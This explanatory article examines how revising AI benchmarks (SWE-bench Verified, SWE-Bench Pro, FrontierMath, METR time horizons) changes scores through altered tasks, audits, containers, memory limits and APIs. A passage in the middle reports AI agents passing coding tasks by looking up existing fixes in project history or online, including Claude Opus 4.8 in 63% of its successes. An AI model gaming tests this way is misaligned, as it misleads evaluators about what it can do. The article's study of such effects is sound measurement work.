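# Revising an AI Capability Benchmark While Keeping Its Results Comparable over Time

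## What changes when a benchmark is revised?

An AI capability benchmark is a set of tasks and a procedure for running and scoring them. Evaluators give the same tasks to successive AI models, and forecasters and policymakers use the scores over time to judge how fast AI is improving. But few benchmarks stay the same for long. Maintainers add, repair and drop tasks, rebuild the software that runs the tests, and replace the software through which the models act. Each of these changes can raise or lower scores even if no model has changed, so a trend line through old and new scores may bend for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

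### The parts of a score

A benchmark score depends on at least six things besides the model: a task suite, an evaluation infrastructure, a scaffold, a budget, a scoring rule and a statistical summary. People nonetheless usually quote it as a property of the model. A task from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, illustrates the role of each. The *task suite* is the set of tasks in a given version of a benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, it consists of 500 "issues" (bug reports and requests) from the public pages of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to resolve each issue by changing the project's code. The research organisation Epoch AI documents its own runs of the benchmark on a page titled *SWE-bench Verified*, in enough detail to follow a task from prompt to score.

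Suppose the issue concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites. The *evaluation infrastructure* is the software and machines that start each task, enforce its limits, record the run and score it. It first opens a container, a small self-contained Linux system with a copy of Django's code. Epoch blocks network access and deletes the code's later history so that the model can't look up the fix that human programmers wrote. The model then receives a prompt with the issue's text, the available tools, its budget and an instruction not to change the tests.

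A language model by itself only produces text. The *scaffold* is the software around it that supplies prompts, tools and memory and runs the model in a loop. (Many sources call this a "harness", but others use that word for the infrastructure.) Epoch's standard scaffold is a simple loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool such as a command line or file editor, sees the output and a reminder of its remaining budget, and repeats. The *budget* is two million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), plus 20 million tokens of earlier text re-read from a cache. A model that exceeds either limit must submit its code as it stands.

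The *scoring rule* counts only the outcome of the project's own unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The infrastructure runs these tests, and a repair that is sound in concept still fails if it renames a method they depend on. The *statistical summary* here is simply the share of tasks solved.

Two organisations can use the same benchmark name for different combinations of these parts. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 do not work reliably on its infrastructure. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch also changed its own procedure in February 2026, when it upgraded the scaffold, the containers and the token limits together, and scores improved significantly. It re-tested key models and now leaves all results from before the upgrade out of its default graph to keep the graph consistent.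 The version log does not show how much each of the three changes contributed to the improvement.

The same model can score differently depending on how it is run. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI describes sending the same questions to the same open models through different hosting companies. Scores differed, sometimes because a host cut answers short or returned errors. One host did not receive the setting for how long GPT-OSS should reason, so the model performed similarly at all three effort levels. For SWE-bench-style tasks, Epoch considers the scaffold the largest single influence within the benchmark's setup. Switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

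Some differences in scores are only noise. When Epoch varied the prompt and the sampling temperature (how random a model's answers are) on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, average scores fell between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, that spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of one unchanged set-up varied within the same range. Attributing a score change to a revision therefore requires first comparing it with the ordinary variation between runs.

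### Why maintainers revise

The most common reason to revise a benchmark is *saturation*, which occurs when the best models solve nearly all the tasks and the benchmark no longer separates them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, enlarged its best-known task suite in January 2026 and already described it as "now nearly saturated" in its progress report for February (METR, 2026). Tom Adamczewski, who develops MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code, said on Epoch AI's podcast that models had saturated many of its early tasks before its release. His colleague Greg Burnham was less troubled by this. In his view, even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of release is informative because it puts a number on what had been an impression, and GPQA, from late 2023, lasted about two years.

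Other revisions repair defects. In August 2024, OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench released SWE-bench Verified to supersede the original test set, along with new container-based software for running it. It contains 500 tasks that human annotators had found unproblematic, with three annotators reviewing each task. Epoch nonetheless estimated that 5–10% of the tasks still contain errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Its harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, has also been repaired, if a vendor's account is right. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, reports that Scale AI released a validated public set of 642 tasks in September 2026. The public set had 731 tasks when the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center would track it.

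A sound task can also lose its value if it leaks into training data, because a model may then have been trained on the problem or its solution. In its review of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI rates this risk as high. It is hard to avoid because the tasks come from public code, which developers can also collect as training data.

A benchmark's software also goes out of date. Some of the 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out have project versions that are no longer compatible with the supporting packages the task specifies. In January 2026, METR replaced its whole infrastructure, moving from Vivaria, which it built in-house in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute that many evaluators use. Changing even one shared software environment could affect dozens of results. In an article on the containers behind the original SWE-bench, Epoch counted 850 Django tasks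 that rely on 12 such environments, or about 70 tasks each.

Finally, a suite may have too few hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that an evaluator needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot. It gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's time-horizon estimate for the model was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR published a further revision on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the revision adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. In one of the tasks that call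 for judgment, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs themselves, whereas METR's earlier suite relied on success criteria that software could check.

### Time horizon and doubling time

Those 12 hours are a *time horizon*, the measure behind most of the trend lines discussed here. A METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced it in March of that year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a given chance of completing, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. When it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from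 quality checks. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

A model's horizon summarises its results on a particular collection of tasks, so a different collection can give a different figure for the same model. In a two-hour horizon, two hours is how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the model has an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time, and on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

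A model's time horizon also depends on the fitted curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. METR (2026) warns that such modelling choices matter more as the suite saturates.

The *doubling time* is how long the horizon of the leading models takes to double, according to a trend fitted across their release dates. The 2025 paper put it at about seven months for the period since 2019. The measure was attractive because it put six years of models on one trend line, from ones that could barely write a coherent paragraph to ones that could write complex programs, which ordinary benchmarks had never done. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a Second Thoughts newsletter essay on METR's first results, explains that models normally master a test, someone builds a harder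 one, and the new scores are not comparable with the old.

### Same level, same ranking, same growth

Results from two versions of a benchmark can be comparable in level, ranking or growth rate. A reader may want comparability of level, where 60% on the new version is as good as 60% on the old. Someone choosing between two models needs only the ranking to hold. A forecaster needs the growth rate to hold, and a revision can change that substantially while preserving the ranking perfectly.

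Take three invented models, A, B and C, released a year apart, and two possible revisions of the benchmark that measures their time horizons.

| | Old version | Revision 1 | Revision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, released in year 0 | 10 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Model B, released in year 1 | 40 min | 20 min | 40 min |
| Model C, released in year 2 | 160 min | 80 min | 320 min |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months |

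All three versions rank the models in the same order. Revision 1 halves every horizon, but each model still has four times the horizon of the one before it. That is two doublings a year, so the doubling time stays at six months. Revision 2 lowers A's horizon, raises C's and leaves B's unchanged, so checking the new version against B alone would show no change. Each model now has eight times the horizon of the one before it, which is three doublings a year, so the doubling time drops to four months.

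The difference matters when someone extrapolates the trend, even though the three models are the same in each case. On the old version, the trend reaches a horizon of 40 working hours about 23 months after C's release. Under Revision 1 it takes about 29 months, because halving the level delays the trend by exactly one doubling time. Under Revision 2 it takes less than 12 months.

METR's move to its enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, resembled Revision 2. The seven models with both old and new estimates in the announcement (METR, 2026) keep their order, but the doubling time for models since 2023 falls from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* took the release mainly as news about AI, calling the faster estimates of progress the most relevant part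 of the update and putting current growth at about tenfold a year. But the old suite already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, which is also about tenfold a year.

Growth is the hardest of the three to preserve because, while a ranking needs only an order, a statement about speed needs an interval scale, on which one more unit always stands for the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, calls such a scale a good y-axis and argues that no measure of AI capability has one. Although an hour is a fixed unit, human working time doesn't solve the problem, because equal multiples of human time need not be equal steps for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time, and found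 that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Fithian's finding is a problem for growth rates even without a revision, because the same doubling time can represent different amounts of improvement at different points on the scale. It also makes revisions harder to judge. When a suite gains longer tasks, the newest models are scored on a part of the scale that the old version covered thinly or not at all, and few earlier results show whether the steps there are the same size as elsewhere.

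Keeping a benchmark unchanged can leave it unable to measure the newest models. Since May 2026, METR's page of estimates has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Keeping that suite would preserve the comparison with older models but leave the newest ones, which forecasters and policymakers most want to know about, without reliable estimates. A revised suite can measure those models, but it may measure something slightly different. METR accepted such a change in January 2026, when it judged the better suite "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated". Evaluators can measure at least part of the change by running some of the same models on both versions and estimating a rule that converts one set of scores into the other, which is called linking. This works only while the older models are still available to run. METR re-estimated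 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates, partly because some of the others were no longer public.

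## How do added, removed and repaired tasks move scores?

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so changing the mix of tasks changes the score even if every model performs as before. This is the *composition effect*. For example, an invented suite has 80 short tasks and 20 long ones. Model A solves 60 of the short tasks and 2 of the long ones. Model B, released a year later, solves 72 short tasks and 8 long ones. The maintainers then add 60 long tasks, and each model solves the same share of them as it did of the old long tasks.

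| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks solved | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| Long tasks solved | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Score with 80 short and 20 long tasks | 62% | 80% | 18 points |
| Score with 80 short and 80 long tasks | 42.5% | 65% | 22.5 points |

Both scores drop, but the wider gap between the models is more misleading. The overall gap is a weighted average of the gaps on short and long tasks, and the added tasks raise the weight of long tasks from a fifth to a half. The measured rate of progress therefore rises from 18 to 22.5 points a year, although neither model has changed. Adding 60 short tasks instead would have lowered it to about 17.

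The ranking stays the same here because B leads on both short and long tasks. A model that solves 78 of the short tasks and 4 of the long ones would score 82% before the change, ahead of B, and 59% after it, behind B.

Real suites are just as uneven. According to Scale AI's page for SWE-Bench Pro, models solved fewer than 10% of the tasks from some software projects, while certain models solved more than 50% of those from others. Dropping one of the difficult projects would raise every score. The page also compares results on the public tasks with results on 276 private ones from start-ups' code. GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.1 on the public tasks (23.1% to 22.7%) but trailed it on the private ones (14.9% to 17.8%). Both leads are small enough to be chance, but they show that even a small change in the tasks might reverse a close ranking.

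Removing tasks also changes the mix, and it leaves no results for the tasks removed. For example, Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model that solves 400 of them scores 82.6%, but on the full set it could score anything from 80.0% to 83.2%, depending on how many of the other 16 it solves. Anthropic has since got the full set to work and, as Epoch AI notes, has used all 500 tasks for its later releases.

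Readers can undo a composition effect if the maintainers publish results for each task. In the invented suite, readers would keep counting short tasks as 80% of the score and long tasks as 20%. This returns A and B to 62% and 80%, now calculated from four times as many long tasks.

### Where hard tasks add precision

Maintainers mostly add hard tasks to counter saturation. How much a new task helps depends on the model being tested. An evaluator learns very little from a task the model is almost certain to fail or almost certain to solve, and learns the most when the outcome is uncertain.

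An *item response model* is a statistical formula that predicts success from a test-taker's ability and a task's difficulty, both on one scale. In its simplest form, a task that an AI model solves with probability *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about that model's ability. That is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 at a 10% chance and about 0.01 at a 1% chance. The margin of error in the ability estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the total information from all tasks.

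For model A, the 60 new long tasks contribute 60 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.4 units and raise the total from 16.8 to 22.2. For model B, they contribute 60 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 14.4 units and raise the total from 12.0 to 26.4. They therefore cut B's margin of error by a third and A's by only 13%. For a much weaker model, they would lower the score and leave the margin of error almost unchanged.

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, is an extreme case of a test with tasks that no model solves. It consists of unpublished research-level problems, of which Epoch used 48 for scoring. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that before Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro, all earlier models together had solved 13 of them. The other 35 lowered every model's score equally, so they didn't help compare models. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 11 of the 13 and four of the 35, and those four separated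 it from the earlier models. A problem that no model solves may also be broken rather than just difficult, and readers can't tell which from the score.

### What the suite is a sample of

A *sampling rule* defines what a benchmark score estimates by stating which tasks the suite represents and in what proportions. For example, a rule might specify a random draw from all issues that certain software projects resolved in a given year. If new tasks are drawn by the same rule from the same population, the score estimates the same quantity as before, but more precisely.

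Without such a rule, maintainers add whatever tasks are available, easy to score automatically or hard for current models. Each choice may be sensible, but together they change the mix of tasks being averaged. Difficulty is most likely to drift, because maintainers look for tasks that the newest models fail. METR, for example, added longer tasks in January 2026.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, lists poorly specified task selection among the main weaknesses of current evaluations. It compares the scores of 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with those of 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a successor meant to be harder. The later models scored markedly higher. The averages alone can't show whether the models had become more able, the test had become too easy for them or its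 questions had leaked into their training data. The paper proposes publishing every model's result on every task. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

Filtering out bad tasks can also change what a benchmark measures. To make SWE-bench Verified, engineers screened 1,699 of the original problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Scale AI objects to this kind of filtering because working out what an unclear request means is part of a developer's job. For SWE-Bench Pro, it had experts add the missing context to unclear descriptions instead, which keeps the problems in the suite but still removes the ambiguity.

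### Audits that start from failures

Repairs can bias a score if auditors select tasks to check because a model failed them. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 tasks correctly, but faulty scoring rejects 8 of the right answers and accepts 5 of the wrong ones, so its score is 67%. The auditors examine the 33 failures and find the 8 correct answers, but they cannot find the 5 wrong answers that passed. Repairing the 8 tasks raises the score to 75%, which is further from the true 70% than 67% was. Dropping those tasks instead would raise the score to 73%.

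The choice of which tasks to audit can also favour particular models. If auditors check only the tasks that one model fails, they will miss unfair tests that this model happens to pass but other models fail.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit that began this way. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the code that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One task described a single bug in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, but its tests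 covered three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

These faults reject correct code, as one would expect from an audit of failures. The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, so it is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of all 500, and did not cover the other 362. The benchmark's error rate is therefore at least 16.4%, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10%.

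OpenAI found undeserved passes by other means. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included the name of a parameter that the tests required but the task description never stated. The model apparently knew the name from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, and each could reproduce parts of the original descriptions or fixes. Loosening the unfair tests would have raised scores and left these passes in place. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead of repairing it, so there is no repaired score to measure the bias against.

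OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, after auditing SWE-Bench Pro as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this audit, which had a broader design. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

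Unlike the February audit, this one had a category for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The agents' review put 4.1% of the benchmark in that category, and the engineers' review put 9.4% there. Repairing those tasks could lower scores, so the prediction that repairs raise scores is less certain here. But the audit was probably still better at catching tasks where correct solutions fail than tasks where incorrect ones pass, because its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. A task that every model wrongly passes has no such records, and nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as closely.

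The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, which also counts tasks whose tests are too lenient. If each task counts only under its main fault, leaving those tasks out lowers OpenAI's two figures to about 23% and 25%, which roughly agrees with the post.

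Audits of successful runs find the opposite error, in which a model gets credit for a fix it didn't work out itself. According to a blog post by Hyrax (2026), Cursor, which makes a programming tool and its own models, examined successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successes. CAIS also found agents looking up fixes in the project's recorded history and over the network, the two routes that Epoch blocks on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for this reason.

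When Cursor closed off both routes, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That is a large drop, but looked-up fixes had accounted for 63% of the model's passes, or about 55 points of its original score, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks unaided. Counting suspect passes is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the repaired tasks. The same is true of counting suspect failures, since a model may still fail a repaired task because its solution is wrong.

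These errors make the headline trend on SWE-Bench Pro hard to interpret. OpenAI notes that the leading score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could honestly exceed 70%. But some of the broken tasks are too easy rather than impossible, and models may have passed other tasks by looking up the fixes. The starting score was also low for reasons unrelated to the tasks. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale AI's first results but 36.3% on Scale AI's project website, where the runs had no cost cap and allowed up to 250 turns per task.

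It is unclear whether Scale has since repaired the benchmark. Morph describes a validated set of 642 tasks released in September 2026, but in late October Scale AI's own page still described 731 public tasks and mentioned neither a second version nor OpenAI's audit. If Morph is right and the new set is a subset of the old one, Scale removed 89 tasks. That is fewer than half of the 200 broken tasks in OpenAI's lower count, so Scale would have had to repair the others or disagree that they were broken.

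### FrontierMath before and after its repair

FrontierMath shows more clearly how a repair affects scores, because a few systems have results on both versions. Mathematicians who rechecked a random sample of problems for Epoch AI found errors in about 1 in 20. A later AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page.

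Epoch AI released the corrected FrontierMath benchmark on 12 June 2026. According to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. The revision affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. Two Tier 4 problems are public and do not count towards scores, so a Tier 4 score is now a share of 41 problems instead of 48.

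Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports similar rankings and higher scores "across the board" after the review of FrontierMath. Scores probably rose because the benchmark's answers, often large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, are very hard to guess. When an answer key is wrong, a model almost never matches it by accident, while a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem whose statement had an error. Several models had given the right answer to the question as written, which was not the answer Epoch expected. Selective auditing is an unlikely explanation for the higher scores, since the review covered all the tiers.

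Such errors can look like a limit on what models can do. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems had been solved by any model on any run, and guessed that even many more runs would not bring this to 70%. But 42% of the problems had errors, leaving only about 58% sound, so much of the apparent limit may have come from the answer key.

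Tier 4 scores from before the revision, such as GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% and the 38% in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, come from the old set. Claude Fable 5's 88% comes from the corrected set. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a table drawn largely from Epoch's data, lists later results on the corrected set of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Epoch rescored only some older models. According to its announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, it had added new scores for "a selection of notable models", including recent Claude Opus models, and would soon add scores for Claude Fable 5 and the GPT Pro models. LLM Reference also lists runs of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Pro from 11 and 12 June. Scores on both versions are available for three systems. Most of these scores come from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath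 v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that takes them from secondary leaderboards and news reports. GPT-5.5 Pro's score on the old version comes from LLM Reference, which does not record who ran the test.

| | Old Tier 4 | Corrected Tier 4 | Most that the repair alone could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 72.5% | 70.7% (29 of 41) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% (19 of 48) | 78.0% (32 of 41) | 75.6% (31 of 41) |
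| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | 75.6% (31 of 41) | 85.4% (35 of 41) |

The upper limit in the last column assumes that a system newly solves all 12 corrected problems, had solved none of the 7 removed ones and does exactly as well as before on the 29 that Epoch left unchanged. GPT-5.5 is slightly above this limit and GPT-5.5 Pro is one problem above it. The repair could account for nearly all of their gains, but only if all these assumptions hold. Some of the increase probably comes from chance or from differences in how the two tests were run. Those differences are a particular concern for Google's system, whose old score came from a run without the limits on computation that applied to the other models.

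The same calculation gives an upper limit on how much of the later rise the repair can explain. GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 score is 58 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro's old score. At most 36 of those points come from the repair. Almost 20 are the gap between the two models on the corrected set, which the repair does not affect. The remaining 2 or so come from the one extra problem that GPT-5.5 Pro solved when it was retested. Joining the two scores into one line would show a rise about three times as large as the one on the corrected set.

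The corrections mostly preserved the ranking, although GPT-5.5 Pro overtook Google's system by a single problem. Digital Applied argues that errors do little harm to a ranking if they affect all models proportionally. But the gaps between models changed, because correcting a problem helps only the models that can solve it. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scores 19.5% on the corrected set, 58.5 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. On the old set, the gap was at most 39.6 points, because GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 39.6%. The corrected set therefore shows much faster progress between the same two models.

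Mixing scores from different versions can also distort a ranking. LLM Reference ranks GPT-5.5 Pro eleventh based on its old score of 39.6%, although nearly all the other scores in the table come from the corrected set. With its newer score of 78.0%, it would tie for seventh.

How evaluators rescore models determines whether they can separate the effect of a repair from chance. Epoch used two methods when it fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One fault was in the grading software, so Epoch could re-grade its stored answers, and any change in the score came from the repair alone. The other was in the problem statement. The models had answered the wrong question, so Epoch reran that problem for every model with a score above 10%. For the June revision, comparing each model's old and new results on the 29 unchanged problems would show how much its score moves without any repair. That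 comparison requires results for each problem, not just the totals.

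## How can new infrastructure change scores on the same tasks?

A benchmark can change even if nobody edits its tasks, because the evaluation infrastructure determines what a model can do during a task and which results count. New infrastructure may install different software in a task's container, allow more memory, connect to the model differently or parse its answers differently. Some of these changes shift all scores by similar amounts, but others mostly affect the oldest or newest models and can change the shape of a trend line.

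### Containers that drift or fail

The build instructions for SWE-bench's containers generally don't specify exact versions of the packages that a project depends on. One Django task, for example, allows version 3.3.2 or later of the asgiref package. As Epoch AI explains in its article on these containers, two copies built from the same instructions at different times may therefore differ, and a build fails if a package has disappeared. Such failures may become more common, since some of the tasks date from 2015. Epoch therefore built the containers once and published them for others to use, succeeding with 2,290 of the 2,294.

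Even routine maintenance can break old tasks. To save disk space, Epoch's engineer turned off the cache of pip, the program that installs Python packages, using the setting that current manuals recommend. That setting crashed the old versions of pip that some of the oldest tasks still use. The problem was easy to notice because the tasks' containers would not build. But if a package installs normally and behaves slightly differently, a changed score may be the only sign.

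Epoch AI omits 16 unreliable tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or 3.2% of the 500. This changes a model's score by 3.2% of the difference between its success rates on the other 484 tasks and on these 16. The change could be as large as 3.2 points, if a model solved all of the 484 and none of the 16. Epoch expects a far smaller change, because models on a public leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 at least once. GPT-5 Mini's score on that leaderboard would only fall from 59.9% to 59.8%, which implies that it solved about 10 of the 16.

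The effect could be larger for the best models. If the remaining five tasks are impossible, a model that solves 95% of the 484 tasks and all of the other 11 would score 0.8 points lower on the full set than on the 484. That difference is small, but the best models' scores are now very close. In Vals AI's archived results for the benchmark, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 each solve between 95% and 98% of the tasks in the two largest difficulty groups.

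### Memory, processors and network access

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on how much infrastructure affects scores. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system used this amount as both a guaranteed minimum and a hard limit, so it shut down any container that exceeded its memory even briefly. The leaderboard's system allowed short overruns.

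Anthropic then tested one Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit. It gives figures for three of the settings.

| | Strict limit | Three times the limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure errors | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Score compared with strict limit | – | about 2 points higher, within noise | 6 points higher |

Tripling the limit removed almost two-thirds of the errors but barely changed the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit then raised the score by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every avoided crash became a success, more than half of that gain must have come from something else.

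Anthropic says scores changed because the model could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. For example, one task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models first install many data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. Others program the mathematics themselves, which needs much less memory. A more generous limit therefore helps some models more than others and could reverse a close ranking.

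The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory settings, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. The effect went in the same direction for several of Anthropic's own models, but Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously. It recommends a hard limit well above the guaranteed amount, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench, three times the recommended amount met that condition. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

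Network access also affects some models more than others. When Cursor kept models from looking up existing fixes online or in the project's history, its own model Composer 2.5 fell 20.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell 14 points. The gap between them widened from 12 to 19 points.

The first containers that Epoch AI published for SWE-bench included the Git history. Epoch's engineer saw that a model could exploit this history but thought models of the time were unlikely to do so. If that was right, the history had little effect on older scores but inflated later ones, making progress look faster than it was. Removing the history would then lower the newest scores most.

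### Token and time limits

Raising a token limit lets a model take more steps, but the number of steps rises less than proportionally. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the whole conversation so far, so total token use grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model has processed about 1,000 × *n*² tokens after *n* steps. When Epoch timed its new containers, it allowed 300,000 tokens per task, which would stop this model after about 17 steps. The current limit of 20 million re-read tokens is 67 times as high but would stop it after about 141 steps, only about eight times as many.

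Raising a limit helps only the runs that would otherwise have reached it. Epoch AI has seen models reach its current limits only in abnormal cases, such as when they are stuck in a loop, so a further increase should hardly change scores. The infrastructure also has to count tokens correctly. In February 2026, Epoch fixed a bug that miscounted reasoning tokens for Google's models. Epoch does not expect the fix to change existing scores, because the bug had not affected any model already tested.

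When tasks have a time limit, scores also depend on how fast the machines run and how quickly the model's host responds. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but the staff have not measured this effect.

### How the evaluator reaches the model

Evaluators usually send prompts to a model through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program use another. Many hosts support the same format, OpenAI's Chat Completions, so an evaluator can test many models with one program. But that format may not support everything a model can do. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI reports up to 3% better results on SWE-bench Verified with its Responses interface, and MiniMax, an AI developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test in which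 a model serves a simulated customer. Both companies are promoting their own interfaces, so these figures may be too high.

For open models, the evaluator also has to choose a host. Epoch compared hosts by running GPT-OSS 120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 and two versions of Kimi K2 on GPQA-Diamond. It averaged four runs for each host, and every model's score differed between hosts. Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived, and others cut answers off before the length they advertised. GPT-OSS 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens on this test, so Epoch excluded hosts that could not provide them.

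The differences were noticeably worse for GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than for the established Qwen3. Hosts often have bugs when a model is released and fix them later, but independent evaluators want to test it immediately. The newest point on a trend line may therefore be too low, and a retest months later could raise it even though the model hasn't changed.

Prompts also vary, even on a simple multiple-choice test. Epoch compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found that each worded its prompt differently and that default sampling temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. Epoch also tested different prompts and temperatures on GPT-OSS at high reasoning effort. Average scores spanned six points, or about 12 answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test was too small to distinguish an effect of a few points from chance, so prompts may still affect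 scores. Epoch expects prompts to matter more on tasks where the model has to act over many steps.

### Errors and unreadable answers

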